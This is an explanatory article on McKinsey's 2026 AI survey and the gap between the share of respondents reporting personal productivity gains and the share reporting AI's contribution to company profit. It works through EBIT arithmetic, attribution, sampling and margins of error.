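# McKinsey's 2026 AI survey and the gap between personal productivity and company profit

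## The finding and the terms it uses

Every year the consulting firm McKinsey surveys people about how their organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) and what they gain from it. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reported the latest results on 25 August. The 1,719 respondents, in 97 countries, filled in an online questionnaire between 4 May and 8 June.

Eighty per cent of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, and 37% said it had contributed to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT), a measure of profit. About 6% were "AI high performers", McKinsey's term for respondents who attributed at least 5% of their organisation's EBIT to AI and described the value from it as "significant". The 37% and 6% figures had barely changed since the 2025 survey, although more respondents now said their organisations were "scaling"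 AI, McKinsey's word for extending it across an organisation after experiments and pilots.

Most people think AI helps them work, but far fewer think it has helped their employer make money. Dan Tinkoff, the report's first author, calls this gap striking. In McKinsey's *Four perspectives on what matters now in AI*, he suggests that the gap exists because an AI tool can speed up an existing task, but changing the economics of a process requires redesigning the whole workflow.

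McKinsey sells advice to companies and governments on subjects including mergers, operations and technology. Advice on AI brought in about 40% of its revenue, according to a 2025 Wall Street Journal report cited in Futurism's *Consult and Sulk*. Two of the survey report's authors, Tinkoff and Lieven Van der Veken, are global leaders of McKinsey's AI arm, QuantumBlack.

Articles about the survey kept appearing well into November 2026. The answers in them date from May and June.

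### EBIT, and why the margin matters

EBIT is revenue minus operating costs. Operating costs include wages, rent, materials, software and wear on equipment. They exclude interest on loans and tax on profits, which depend more on how a firm borrows and where it pays tax than on how well it is run. Operating profit is a more familiar name for almost the same quantity, and the difference doesn't matter here.

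Three invented firms each have revenue of $100 million and staff costs of $30 million. They differ only in their other costs, and therefore in their margin, which is EBIT as a share of revenue. AI then lets each firm cut its staff costs by $1 million, and nothing else changes.

| | Middling firm | Low-margin firm | High-margin firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Staff costs | 30 | 30 | 30 |
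| Other operating costs | 60 | 68 | 40 |
| **EBIT** | **10** | **2** | **30** |
| EBIT after AI saves 1 | 11 | 3 | 31 |
| Saving as a share of the new EBIT | 9% | 33% | 3% |

The saving is the same in all three columns, but honest respondents would attribute a third of EBIT to AI at the low-margin firm and 3% at the high-margin firm, which is below McKinsey's 5% threshold.

If a firm's EBIT without AI is *E* and AI saves it *s*, AI's share of EBIT is *s* / (*E* + *s*). For that share to reach 5%, *s* must be at least *E* / 19. The middling firm therefore needs to save 0.53, or just under 2% of its staff costs. The low-margin firm needs 0.11, about a third of 1% of its staff costs. The high-margin firm needs 1.58, more than 5% of its staff costs, so it has to save fifteen times as much with AI as the low-margin firm to get the same label. (For a firm making a loss, a "share of EBIT" has no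 sensible meaning.) The 37% figure is less affected by this problem because any positive contribution counts towards it, however small.

A firm's spending on AI also reduces its EBIT. Suppliers bill much of it as token costs, a charge for each unit of text that a model reads or writes, which would fall under other operating costs in the table. Suppose the middling firm saves 1 on staff and spends 0.6 on tokens. Its EBIT rises by 0.4. If it spends 1.2 instead, its EBIT falls by 0.2, even though its staff are working faster.

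### Three things called productivity

The 80% figure reflects people's own impressions of their productivity. Tinkoff and colleagues gave people who use AI in their jobs a list of possible experiences and asked which ones applied, and 80% chose "improves my productivity". The survey did not measure their output. The figure also doesn't show how much they gained, because it would be 80% whether each of those people had gained 1% or 50%.

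By "productivity", economists usually mean labour productivity, which is measured output per hour worked. If an analyst who used to write a market summary in five hours now does it in four, the time saving is 20%, but output per hour rises by 25%, from a fifth of a summary to a quarter. The two percentages describe the same change and are easy to confuse. Measuring it means counting the summaries and the hours, and checking that the new summaries are as good as the old ones. This is feasible for customer-service calls or insurance claims, but much harder for the work of senior executives, who make up a large part of McKinsey's sample.

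Managers and investors often look at another measure, revenue per employee. If the middling firm has 500 employees, its revenue per employee is $200,000. Suppose everyone there now does in four hours what used to take five, but the firm sells no more than before and employs just as many people. Revenue per employee is still $200,000. If the firm also cuts its prices by 10% and sells the same amount, the figure drops to $180,000, even though output per hour has risen by a quarter. Revenue per employee can also rise for reasons unrelated to anyone's work. At the original prices, moving 50 of the jobs to an outside contractor would raise it to about $222,000.

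Mixing up these meanings can make two surveys seem to contradict each other. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. This need not contradict McKinsey's 80%, because these executives were judging a whole firm. An executive could give that answer and still truthfully tell McKinsey that AI saves an hour a day on email. The executives' forecasts suggest that they took productivity to mean output per employee. For the next three years, they expected AI to raise output at their firms by 0.8%, cut employment by 0.7% and raise productivity by 1.4%. Producing 0.8% more with 0.7% fewer people works out at about 1.5% more per person, which is close to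 the 1.4% they forecast.

### People and their organisations

The 80% and the 37% can both be true because people are describing themselves in the first case and the organisation they work for in the second. For example, a lawyer at a manufacturer with 2,000 employees who now reviews contracts in half the time would say yes to the first question. On the second, the lawyer might well say no, or that it's impossible to tell from the legal department.

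The 43 points between the two figures are therefore a difference between two percentages of people. They don't measure how much value was lost before it reached the accounts. Loran (2026), in *80% of employees feel more productive from AI*, an opinion piece in Fortune, more or less treats them as if they did, concluding that almost two-thirds of organisations have so far turned none of their staff's gains into profit. That conclusion is too strong, because the people outside the 37% did not report a contribution to profit, which is weaker than reporting that there was none.

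Loran also describes respondents as companies, with a headline that refers to 37% "of companies" seeing the gains in profit. The summary of an earlier Fortune article by Estrada (2026), *The companies getting the most from AI are rethinking how work gets done*, makes the same mistake. So does Tinkoff's commentary in the McKinsey report, which refers to "37 percent of organizations", although the list of key findings a few pages earlier correctly uses "respondents". McKinsey collected answers from individuals, and its description of the method doesn't rule out several of them sharing an employer. If three people at one bank say yes and one person at a small builder says no, 75% of respondents have reported a gain, but they represent only 50% of the companies.

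### What it takes to credit AI with profit

To say that AI contributed to EBIT is to make a claim about cause and effect. Attribution means judging how much of a result came about because of AI and would not have occurred without it. As a sum:

AI's contribution = actual EBIT − the EBIT the same firm would have had without AI

The first number is in the company's accounts, but the second has to be estimated because the firm without AI does not exist. The answer can vary widely depending on the method.

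Suppose the middling firm brings in AI and its EBIT rises from 10 to 12 the next year. A manager who credits AI with the whole increase will put its share at 2 out of 12, or 17%, above McKinsey's 5% line. But if demand was growing anyway and EBIT would have reached 11.5 without AI, then AI contributed only 0.5, which is about 4% of EBIT and below the line. A manager can also give AI too little credit when profit is flat or falling. If EBIT falls from 10 to 9 in a recession but would have fallen to 8 without AI, then AI has added 1 to profit, and a manager looking only at the accounts would probably miss it.

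Loran, a former Google executive, gives an example of how hard this is. An airline worked with Google on software that weighed crews, aircraft, passengers and ground operations together and recommended what to do. The airline's controllers accepted about half of the recommendations at first, and nearly all of them after 18 months. The airline later became one of the most profitable in the world, but its success alone doesn't establish how much of that profit came from the software, because fuel prices, fares and competitors' troubles also affect an airline's profits, often by large amounts.

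The airline's attempt to extend the software across its whole network stalled, which suggests that some operations had it and others did not. An analyst could compare how costs and delays changed in the two groups after the software arrived, using the group without it to estimate what would have happened otherwise. This would only work if the two groups had been following parallel trends beforehand, and they may not have been, because airlines do not choose at random where to try new things. A trial that assigned the software at random would address this problem. For the profit of an entire company, there is usually no similar comparison group. Most executives who answer a question like McKinsey's are probably relying on judgement, sometimes helped by internal estimates.

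### When the gain goes to someone else

A real productivity gain, correctly attributed to AI, may still not increase the firm's profit. Pass-through is the share of the gain that goes to others, such as customers through lower prices or workers through higher wages.

If AI saves the middling firm a tenth of its staff costs, or 3, and the firm keeps all of it, EBIT rises from 10 to 13. But if competitors have the same tools and customers know it, the firm has to cut its prices. If revenue falls from 100 to 98 as a result, EBIT is 98 − 27 − 60 = 11, and customers have received 2 of the 3, a pass-through of two-thirds. If the firm also raises pay by 1, EBIT returns to 10 and pass-through is complete. The firm's staff could then accurately say that AI had made them more productive, even as its finance director reported no contribution to EBIT.

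This also complicates the comparison of margins above. The low-margin firm needed only a tiny saving to reach 5% of EBIT, but thin margins often go with stiff competition, and firms facing stiff competition are the most likely to have to pass their savings on.

Something similar may be happening in consulting. The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients as AI upends industry* (2026) describes companies demanding savings from Accenture and from the Big Four accounting and advisory firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). If those clients get discounts, the consultants will lose revenue even if AI saves them time, and the clients will have lower costs and higher EBIT. But a client's manager who is asked whether AI contributed to the company's profit might not think to count the lower consulting bill.

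## What McKinsey's 2026 survey asked and found

The survey's respondents work in every region of the world and at every level of seniority. Thirty-six per cent work for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, a size that very few firms reach.

Response rates varied by country, so Tinkoff and colleagues weighted the answers by each country's share of world GDP (gross domestic product, the value of everything an economy produces). If a country accounts for 20% of world GDP but only 10% of respondents, each answer from it counts double. Answers from the largest economies therefore carry most of the weight in the 80% and the 37%. The weights adjust only for country, so they don't correct the tilt towards large organisations.

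### What people said about their own work

McKinsey's survey listed 13 possible experiences with AI at work, seven good and six bad. Eighty percent of respondents chose "Improves my productivity", far more than chose any other. Half said AI helped them make better decisions, and about half said it helped them develop new skills. The other benefits listed were creativity, clearer thinking, better focus and a more enjoyable job.

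Answers to the productivity question varied little by rank. Tinkoff and colleagues split respondents into four levels, from chief executives and their immediate colleagues down to "individual contributors", who manage nobody. The figure was between 76% and 81% at each level.

Reports of strain differed more by rank. Among midlevel managers and individual contributors, 47% reported a strain, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers. The strains were stress, mental fatigue, pressure to take on more work, feeling overwhelmed by the volume of AI output, harm to one's critical thinking, and career anxiety. Career anxiety was fairly uncommon, at 13% of all respondents.

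If at least 76% of the midlevel managers and individual contributors found AI good for their productivity and 47% reported a strain, then at least 23% must have reported both.

Some of the strains could affect profit as well as morale. A manager might use AI to write three reports in the time one used to take, leaving five colleagues to read all three. The manager could honestly report higher productivity and the colleagues too much AI output, while the company may be no better off. The survey results don't show how often this happens.

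### Profit stayed flat while AI spread

In the 2026 survey, 37% of respondents said AI had contributed to EBIT. *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025) reported 39% the year before, and most of those respondents credited AI with less than 5% of EBIT. McKinsey treats the two-point drop as no change, which is fair, because chance could easily produce a difference of that size between two samples like these.

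Some press coverage made the result sound stronger than it was. Estrada wrote that 37% saw a "meaningful" impact on EBIT, although even a tiny contribution counts towards the figure. The mistake is easy to make because Tinkoff and colleagues use the same word in their closing paragraphs. ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains* describes AI as "finally paying off" in its headline, but the article correctly reports that the share has not changed since last year.

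AI use did spread. Among organisations using AI, the share that respondents described as scaling it rose from 38% to 44%, the share running pilots (a first real use somewhere in the business) rose from 30% to 34%, and the share still experimenting fell from 32% to 22%. The share of respondents who said their organisations used AI in three or more business functions, such as marketing, IT or human resources, rose from 51% to 56%.

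Much of the change came from large organisations. Fifty-four per cent of respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue said AI was scaling across the enterprise, compared with a third at smaller ones. AI agents are systems that plan and carry out several steps of a task on their own. At large organisations, the share scaling them in at least one function rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while at smaller ones it stayed at 22%. Chatbots were still the most widely scaled tool, at 47%.

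Wider use with no more profit is weak evidence against AI, because six extra points of scaling could never have moved the profit figure very far, even if scaling and profit were strongly linked. Suppose that 60% of respondents at organisations scaling AI report a contribution to EBIT, compared with 20% of everyone else. When the scaling group grows from 38% to 44%, the overall share reporting a contribution rises from 35.2% to 37.6%. That gain of 2.4 points is hardly bigger than the drop that McKinsey rightly ignores.

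The flat result is weak evidence on whether scaling AI pays. In McKinsey's 2025 report, companies that reported an effect on EBIT tended to be further along in scaling. This suggests some link, though it could also mean that profitable companies can afford to scale. The flat result does count against a broad jump in the number of people who see profit from AI, even though the tools improved a great deal between the two surveys.

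Respondents also credited AI with benefits that may or may not turn into profit later. The most common were better innovation, an edge over competitors, and more satisfied customers and employees.

### Savings inside business functions

McKinsey also asked respondents whose organisations used AI in a given function how it had changed that function's costs and revenue over the past 12 months. The table shows the three functions with the most reports of lower costs and the three with the most reports of higher revenue. A "small" change is a fall in costs of 10% or less, or a rise in revenue of 5% or less.

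| Function | Effect of AI | Reported the effect | Reported a small effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain management | Lower costs | 41% | 28% |
| Service operations | Lower costs | 38% | 25% |
| Manufacturing | Lower costs | 37% | 28% |
| Marketing and sales | Higher revenue | 37% | 21% |
| Product and service development | Higher revenue | 36% | 18% |
| Software engineering | Higher revenue | 31% | 15% |

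Most of the reported savings were small. In manufacturing, only 1% of respondents said AI had cut costs by 20% or more. Revenue in software engineering was a partial exception, with 11% reporting a rise of more than 10%.

The 41% for supply chains is not directly comparable with the 37% for EBIT, because it is a share of only those respondents whose organisations use AI in supply chain management. If one in five respondents belonged to that group, the 41% would be about 8% of all respondents.

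Comparing these figures with last year's is also risky, because the questions changed. In 2025, Singla and colleagues asked about individual uses of AI and then added up the answers by function, whereas the 2026 survey asked about each function as a whole. Depending on the function, between 44% and 56% of respondents in 2025 reported lower costs and between 52% and 67% reported higher revenue, far more than in 2026. The change in wording may explain much of the fall. If so, the fall seems to be a smaller version of the gap between the 80% and the 37%, since more people report a gain when a question is closer to one particular use of AI.

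Some respondents reported savings in a function but no contribution to EBIT. Both can be true. For example, the middling firm from the earlier table has revenue of 100 and EBIT of 10 (in millions of dollars). If its supply chain department costs 5 a year to run and AI cuts that by 8%, the firm saves 0.4. But the IT department pays 0.25 for the software and tokens, and in the same year a competitor forces the firm to trim its prices, which reduces revenue by 0.5. EBIT falls to 10 + 0.4 − 0.25 − 0.5 = 9.65, so the finance director sees lower profit even though the head of the supply chain correctly reports an 8% saving.

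In this example, EBIT would have been 9.5 without AI, so AI contributed only 0.15. A finance director could easily miss that, because one price cut that year cost more than three times as much and half the calculation is in another department's budget.

Savings in one function can also fail to raise profit because the organisation spends them elsewhere. McKinsey itself may be an example. According to The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional*, the firm's back office increased its output by 10% with 25% fewer people, or about 47% more output per person. Client-facing roles grew by 25%. If McKinsey spent the money it saved on research analysts and administrators on hiring consultants, EBIT would not rise until the new consultants brought in more in fees than they cost.

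ICTbusiness' *AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns* concludes that the gains in individual functions are not yet consistently large enough to change overall EBIT. The many small savings in the table fit that conclusion, but it is still an inference, because organisations would give the same answers if AI had raised their profit and they couldn't tell.

### Spending on AI, and software left unbought

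Twenty-eight per cent of respondents said AI took up more than a tenth of their organisation's information and communication technology budget. Suppose the middling firm has a technology budget of 5 and spends a tenth of it, 0.5, on AI. Reaching McKinsey's 5% threshold requires a net gain of 0.53, so the firm needs a gross gain of 1.03, almost twice what it would need if AI were free.

One respondent in five said operating costs, including token costs, had constrained their organisation's use of AI. The share ranged from 12% in consumer goods and retail to 25% in technology. About one in ten reported such limits for each of chatbots, agents and software coding agents. As examples of this cost pressure, ITPro cites Uber, which used up its annual AI budget in four months, and Accenture, which asked staff to stop using AI for basic tasks.

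Michael Chui, who co-wrote the survey, explains in McKinsey's commentary that bills are rising despite falling token prices because organisations' token use has grown faster than prices have dropped. If the price halves and use triples, the bill goes up by 50%. Chui says this applies especially to complex reasoning and to software development by agents, where companies want the most capable models.

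Sixty per cent of respondents still expected their organisations to invest more in AI over the next year. Higher spending may be a sensible bet on later returns, but for now it makes a positive contribution to EBIT harder to achieve.

Thirty-two per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the same thing itself with AI coding tools. The figure was 41% in technology and 17% in the public and social sector. Lieven Van der Veken sees this as a sign that companies want more control over their technology and rely less on outside partners.

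The effect of these decisions on profit is hard to trace, because a licence that a company never bought doesn't appear in its accounts as a saving. To calculate the saving, someone has to estimate what the company would otherwise have paid and subtract the cost of building and maintaining the replacement. The 32% also doesn't show the amounts involved, since one small feature was enough for a respondent to answer yes.

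### Fewer job cuts than respondents had expected

Wages are a large cost in most organisations, so cutting jobs is one of the most direct ways to turn saved time into profit. In the 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year. In 2026, 14% of respondents at organisations using AI said it had contributed to an overall decline in their workforce. Two-thirds reported little or no change.

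Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered both surveys, so the discrepancy probably didn't arise because the two samples contained mostly different people. The second survey came about ten and a half months after the first, which gave the forecasts slightly less than a year to come true, but that difference seems too small to explain a figure less than half the size of the forecast.

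Respondents have not become more cautious in their forecasts. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* shows that 39% now expect AI to reduce their organisation's headcount over the coming year, while 43% expect little or no change and 10% expect an increase. Because job losses fell short of the last round of forecasts, the 39% figure is better evidence of what managers believe or intend than of what will happen.

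The small number of reported job cuts may partly explain the flat profit figure. If an organisation saves its employees time but keeps paying all of them for the same hours, its wage bill doesn't change, so any gain in profit has to come from higher sales or lower costs elsewhere. Some organisations seem to have managed this, since at least about 23% of respondents reported a contribution to EBIT without a smaller workforce. That minimum assumes that all of the 14% who reported a smaller workforce also reported a contribution.

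A question about overall decline in headcount can also miss savings from avoided hiring. If a company would have hired 50 people but hired none because of AI, its future wage bill is lower even though its headcount hasn't fallen.

### How McKinsey explains the gap

McKinsey mostly blames the gap on the way organisations use AI. For example, an insurance claims handler might use AI to summarise a file in five minutes instead of thirty. If the claim then waits two days for a supervisor's signature, as it always did, the customer hardly notices, and the insurer still employs the same people. To change the economics, the insurer might let software settle small, well-documented claims and send supervisors only the doubtful ones. Tinkoff has this kind of change in mind when he talks about redesigning a workflow.

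Tinkoff is fairly optimistic about it. He thinks employees have become fluent with AI, partly on their own and partly through tools their employers gave them, and that leaders can now build on that fluency. The 80% would then be groundwork for later profits. Tara Balakrishnan, another author, puts more weight on the difficulty. Organisations can take in only so much change at once, and Balakrishnan thinks this limit increasingly matters more than the technology does.

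Other McKinsey articles make related arguments. An earlier one, described by The Next Web, compares AI with the arrival of electricity in factories. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and left the rest of the factory unchanged. The larger gains came later, when small motors allowed them to rearrange the machines around the work. *The new productivity paradox*, on the United Kingdom, blames "leakage", meaning that productivity gains often drain away where nobody is actively pursuing the benefits of AI. The summary of *The decision dividend* says the largest gains come from faster decisions and better use of existing assets, and that labour savings alone are rarely enough.

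The redesign explanation is plausible, and the survey offers some support for it: nearly three-quarters of the high performers said they had fundamentally redesigned workflows, against a quarter of other respondents. But the explanation predates the 2026 results, as Singla and colleagues were already calling workflow redesign a key success factor in 2025. The survey also wasn't designed to test it against the alternatives. An organisation could redesign its work well and still report productive staff and no visible profit, because its AI bill cancels out its savings or its customers take the gain through lower prices.

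McKinsey also has a commercial interest in this explanation. As The Next Web points out, the remedies McKinsey recommends closely match the long transformation projects it sells. The advice may still be right, but McKinsey would have the same reason to give it if the explanation were wrong.

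## What the survey's numbers can and cannot show

### One box on a list

The 80% is the share who ticked "Improves my productivity" on a list. The list also included six complaints, but none was "slows me down" or anything similar. Someone who left the productivity box empty may have noticed no difference, lost time, or just skimmed the list. So the survey can't show how many people became less productive because of AI.

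Only people who use AI in their own jobs got the question, 1,490 of the 1,719 respondents according to the counts printed with the results. This is sensible, since people who never use AI have no experience to describe, but it raises the figure because it also leaves out people who tried AI and gave up on it. If AI did nothing for the other 229 people, the share of all respondents who felt more productive is 80% × 1,490 / 1,719, or about 69%.

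The 1,490 respondents are also very senior. Of these, 654 are "C-level", such as chief executives and chief financial officers, and another 424 are executives or senior managers. Together they make up 72% of the group, while the 195 individual contributors make up 13%. In most workforces the proportions are closer to the reverse.

This makes little difference to the 80% figure, which was at least 76% at every rank. A sample made up mostly of individual contributors who answered the same way would still come out in the high seventies. A more serious problem is that individual contributors who fill in a McKinsey questionnaire about AI are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, and may use it more and like it better. Giving their answers more weight wouldn't correct for that difference.

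And even a typical worker can misjudge their own speed, as controlled experiments have found.

### Who knows whether AI raised profit?

Respondents can judge their own working day from memory, but to judge AI's effect on EBIT they need to know roughly what the profit was and have some idea what it would have been without AI. Many people don't see their employer's accounts in any detail, especially at private companies.

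The 2025 survey gives an idea of how many respondents felt unable to judge. Singla and colleagues asked people at organisations using AI how it had affected nine aspects of the organisation over the past year, and published the "don't know" answers. Four of the nine were:

| Effect of AI, 2025 survey | Improved | No effect | Worsened | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 64% | 21% | 1% | 14% |
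| Cost | 38% | 31% | 7% | 24% |
| Profitability | 36% | 36% | 2% | 26% |
| Organic revenue growth | 33% | 39% | 1% | 27% |

A quarter of respondents didn't know whether AI had affected profitability, and the rest split almost evenly between "improved" and "no effect". Both "only 36% saw higher profitability" and "half of those with an opinion saw higher profitability" accurately describe these answers, but they leave quite different impressions.

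It's also odd that people were most sure about innovation, which company accounts don't record, and least sure about revenue growth, even though accounts report revenue. Perhaps people who have watched a colleague build something new with AI feel able to answer the innovation question, but know that the revenue question has a right answer they don't have.

McKinsey seems to have been aware of the problem. Singla and colleagues put their question about AI's share of the digital budget only to people who reported knowing their organisation's operating budget. That group was 1,198 of the 1,753 respondents at organisations using AI, or about two-thirds. The profitability question went to all 1,753. Even among the 109 high performers, who had credited AI with at least 5% of EBIT, nine apparently didn't know the budget well enough to be asked about it.

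For 2026, Tinkoff and colleagues report that 13% of respondents didn't know whether AI had changed their organisation's headcount, but they give no such figure for EBIT. They print the wording of the productivity question but not of the EBIT question. The 63% who didn't report a contribution to EBIT therefore include people who saw no effect, saw a negative one or didn't know.

This affects how many respondents illustrate the gap between productivity and profit. McKinsey doesn't say how many people gave both answers, but the totals set limits. If 80% felt more productive and 37% saw a contribution to EBIT, then between 43% and 63% felt more productive but did not report a contribution. (This assumes that the same people answered both questions, which is nearly true.) If the 2026 answers on EBIT split the same way as the 2025 answers on profitability, with 38% saying that AI had no effect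 or a harmful one, then between 18% and 38% of respondents felt more productive and also judged that profit had not benefited. The lower limit is 80 + 38 − 100 = 18.

The survey answers show a gap between personal productivity and company profit. But far fewer people than the headline figures suggest may have looked at their company's results and concluded that AI had added nothing.

### Respondents, employees and companies

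The 37% is probably a share of the 1,521 respondents whose organisations regularly use AI, not of all 1,719, because the 6% reported for high performers probably has that base. Tinkoff and colleagues describe the high performers as 6% "of all respondents", but they count 92 high performers and 1,429 others, which makes 1,521. Ninety-two is 6.0% of 1,521 but only 5.4% of 1,719. The country weights could make this inference less certain, since the counts are unweighted.

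If that's right, and if AI added nothing to profit at organisations that don't regularly use it, the share of the whole sample reporting a contribution is 37% × 1,521 / 1,719 = 32.7%. The matching figure for productivity is 69.3%, so the gap shrinks from 43 points to about 37.

Newspaper readers have mostly seen a different comparison. The headline of *El 80% de empleados gana productividad con IA* (2026), from the Spanish news agency Europa Press, contrasts 80% of employees with 37% of companies, as does Loran's headline. "Employees" is a strange word for a group in which 44% are in the C-suite. In many cases a boss gave both answers, but the word suggests that bosses have failed to profit from their staff's efforts.

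The size of the error in saying "companies", discussed earlier, depends on how the EBIT results differ by organisation size, which McKinsey hasn't published. Among the respondents Tinkoff and colleagues sorted by revenue, 595 work for organisations with at least $1 billion and 1,035 for smaller ones. If 45% of the first group and 32% of the second reported a contribution to EBIT, the average across respondents would be about 37%. But almost all companies are small, so at those rates the share of companies would be about 32%. If smaller organisations had the higher rate and the average were still 37%, the share of companies would be above 37%.

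Benaich (2026), a technology investor, is more careful in *AI adoption in 2026*, a comparison of adoption figures. Benaich warns that McKinsey's "nearly nine in ten" using AI is based on respondents, and is neither a count of all firms nor proof that AI has spread throughout them. Benaich also cites an index from the payments company Ramp, in which 55.9% of the US businesses covered paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. The two figures measure different things, and a firm can use AI without paying for it, but the gap between them is still a reason not to treat McKinsey's respondents as representative of businesses in general.

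### Did the profit figure really fall?

Between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, the share reporting a contribution to EBIT went from 39% to 37%. To see whether that could be luck, treat each survey as a random sample and calculate the margin of error on the difference:

margin = 1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people who answered. The share was 0.39 of 1,753 people in 2025 and 0.37 of 1,521 in 2026, so the square root is 0.017 and the margin is 0.033, or 3.3 percentage points. The 2-point fall is well within that margin. If the true share had not changed, two surveys of this size would still differ by 2 points or more about a quarter of the time. The results are compatible with anything from a real fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 1.

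The true uncertainty is larger, for two reasons. One is the weighting. When some answers count for more than others, the result depends heavily on fewer people, so the sample behaves like a smaller one. Suppose a third of respondents each count as 2 and the rest each count as a half. The average weight is 1, and the average of the squared weights is 1.5. A standard approximation divides the number of respondents by 1.5 to get the effective sample size, so 1,521 people give only about as much information as 1,014 equally weighted ones. If weighting had the same effect in the 2025 survey, the margin would grow from 3.3 points to about 4.1. McKinsey's actual weights could have a larger or smaller effect.

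The other reason is that the formula assumes a random sample, and this isn't one. McKinsey's note on its method describes who responded, but not how McKinsey recruited them or how many people were invited and didn't respond. If AI enthusiasts are more likely to take part, both the 80% and the 37% may be too high, and a larger sample recruited the same way wouldn't correct that.

Such a bias affects the comparison between years less, provided it stays the same. If enthusiasts added 5 points to the profit figure in both surveys, the change between them would be unaffected. The two samples look fairly similar. For example, about a quarter of the respondents in each worked in technology or professional services.

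The 552 people who answered both surveys provide a stronger defence. But Tinkoff and colleagues mention them only in a footnote about job cuts and don't publish this group's EBIT answers, so it isn't clear that the defence also applies to profit.

The repeat respondents' answers would be worth publishing, because following the same people measures change efficiently. If all 552 answered the EBIT question in both years and 110 of them, a fifth, changed their answer, the margin of error on the overall change would be 1.96 × √110 / 552, or 3.7 points. Two separate samples of 552 people each would give a margin of 5.7 points. The repeat respondents alone could therefore measure the change nearly as precisely as the two full surveys do. However, people who agree to fill in the questionnaire twice might be unusual.

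The survey therefore can't distinguish no progress from a little progress. McKinsey would need about 3,100 answers a year, roughly twice what it has, to reduce the margin of error to 2.4 points, the size of the rise in the earlier scaling example.

Some other changes are too big to be due to chance. Scaling itself rose by 6 points, and the share expecting AI to reduce their organisation's headcount rose by 7, both with margins of error of a little over 3 points. The gap between the 80% and the 37% is also too big to be due to chance, since each figure has a margin of 2 to 2.5 points.

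Results for single industries are much less reliable. In healthcare, 39% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying software it could build with AI, the second-highest share of any industry. But only 47 people in healthcare answered that question, which gives a margin of error of about 14 points. The true share could easily be below the 32% average for all industries.

### The profit question since 2020

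Survey respondents have been telling McKinsey since at least 2020 that AI contributes to profit. In McKinsey's *Global survey* (2020), 22% of respondents credited AI with more than 5% of their organisation's EBIT in 2019, and another 48% credited it with less than 5%. The total of 70% is nearly twice the 2026 figure, so at first sight AI appears to have become far less profitable since.

The explanation is mostly that the 2020 percentages cover only respondents whose organisations had adopted AI. Only half of all respondents that year said theirs had, so 70% of all respondents can't have credited AI with profit. The note on method confirms that only the 1,151 respondents, out of 2,395, at organisations that had adopted AI answered questions about its use. Halving the two percentages gives 11% and 24% of all respondents.

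The table does the same for the other editions for which McKinsey published a comparable or nearly comparable figure. The last column is an estimate, calculated by multiplying each result by the share of respondents at organisations using AI.

| Survey | Respondents | At organisations using AI | What they reported | Share of that group | Share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 2,395 | 1,151 | AI gave more than 5% of EBIT | 22% | 11% |
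| June 2020 | 2,395 | 1,151 | AI gave less than 5% of EBIT | 48% | 24% |
| May–June 2021 | 1,843 | 1,013 | AI gave at least 5% of EBIT | 27% | 15% |
| May and August 2022 | 1,492 | 744 | AI gave at least 5% of EBIT | About 25% | About 12% |
| June–July 2025 | 1,993 | 1,753 | AI contributed to EBIT | 39% | 34% |
| May–June 2026 | 1,719 | 1,521 | AI contributed to EBIT | 37% | 33% |

By this measure, 35% of all respondents reported some contribution in 2020, 34% in 2025 and 33% in 2026. That share has barely changed in six years, while the share of organisations using AI has risen from half to almost nine in ten.

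That conclusion depends on whether "less than 5 percent" in 2020 included people who thought AI had contributed nothing. If it did, the share who saw some profit could have been as low as 11%, in which case it has since tripled. McKinsey doesn't say, and the evidence is mixed. The two groups leave out 30% of respondents at organisations using AI. In 2025, 28% either didn't know how AI had affected profitability or said AI had reduced it. If the proportion was similar in 2020, those people would make up nearly all of the missing 30%, and anyone who saw no effect must have been counted under "less than 5 percent".

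On the other hand, McKinsey sorted 1,030 of the 1,151 respondents into those who credited AI with at least a fifth of EBIT and those who didn't, which left out only about a tenth. If these were the people who didn't know, then most of the missing 30% gave some other answer, probably "none". This clue is probably the better one, because it comes from the same survey. A flat line since 2020 is therefore somewhat more likely than a tripling, but the evidence is too weak to support much.

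The figures for large contributions are a bit easier to follow, though their wording also varies. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2021* (2021) compares its 27% with the previous year's 22% and describes both as "at least" 5% of EBIT, although the earlier report used "more than". The 5-point rise exceeds the margin of error of about 3.6 points, and McKinsey took it as a sign that AI's effect on profit was growing.

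AI may have contributed more, since respondents also reported larger cost savings that year. But the 27% refers to profits in 2020, when the pandemic hit many companies, and the same saving is a larger share of a smaller EBIT. If a firm would earn 10 without AI and saves 0.5 with it, AI's share of EBIT is 4.8%. If the 10 falls to 8 in a bad year, the same saving is 5.9% of EBIT, which puts the firm above the 5% line.

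A year later the figure was back to about a quarter. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2022* (2022) called this "in line with" the previous two years, which describes stability rather than the growth reported in 2021.

The July 2024 survey isn't comparable with the others in the series. In McKinsey's *The state of AI*, more than 80% of respondents reported no "tangible" effect on EBIT from generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. The remaining share, under 20%, leaves out the effects of older kinds of AI, such as software that forecasts demand or detects fraud. Respondents who credit AI with a small contribution also might not call it tangible. Both differences make the 2024 figure lower, and there is no way to tell how much of the apparent doubling to 39% in 2025 they explain.

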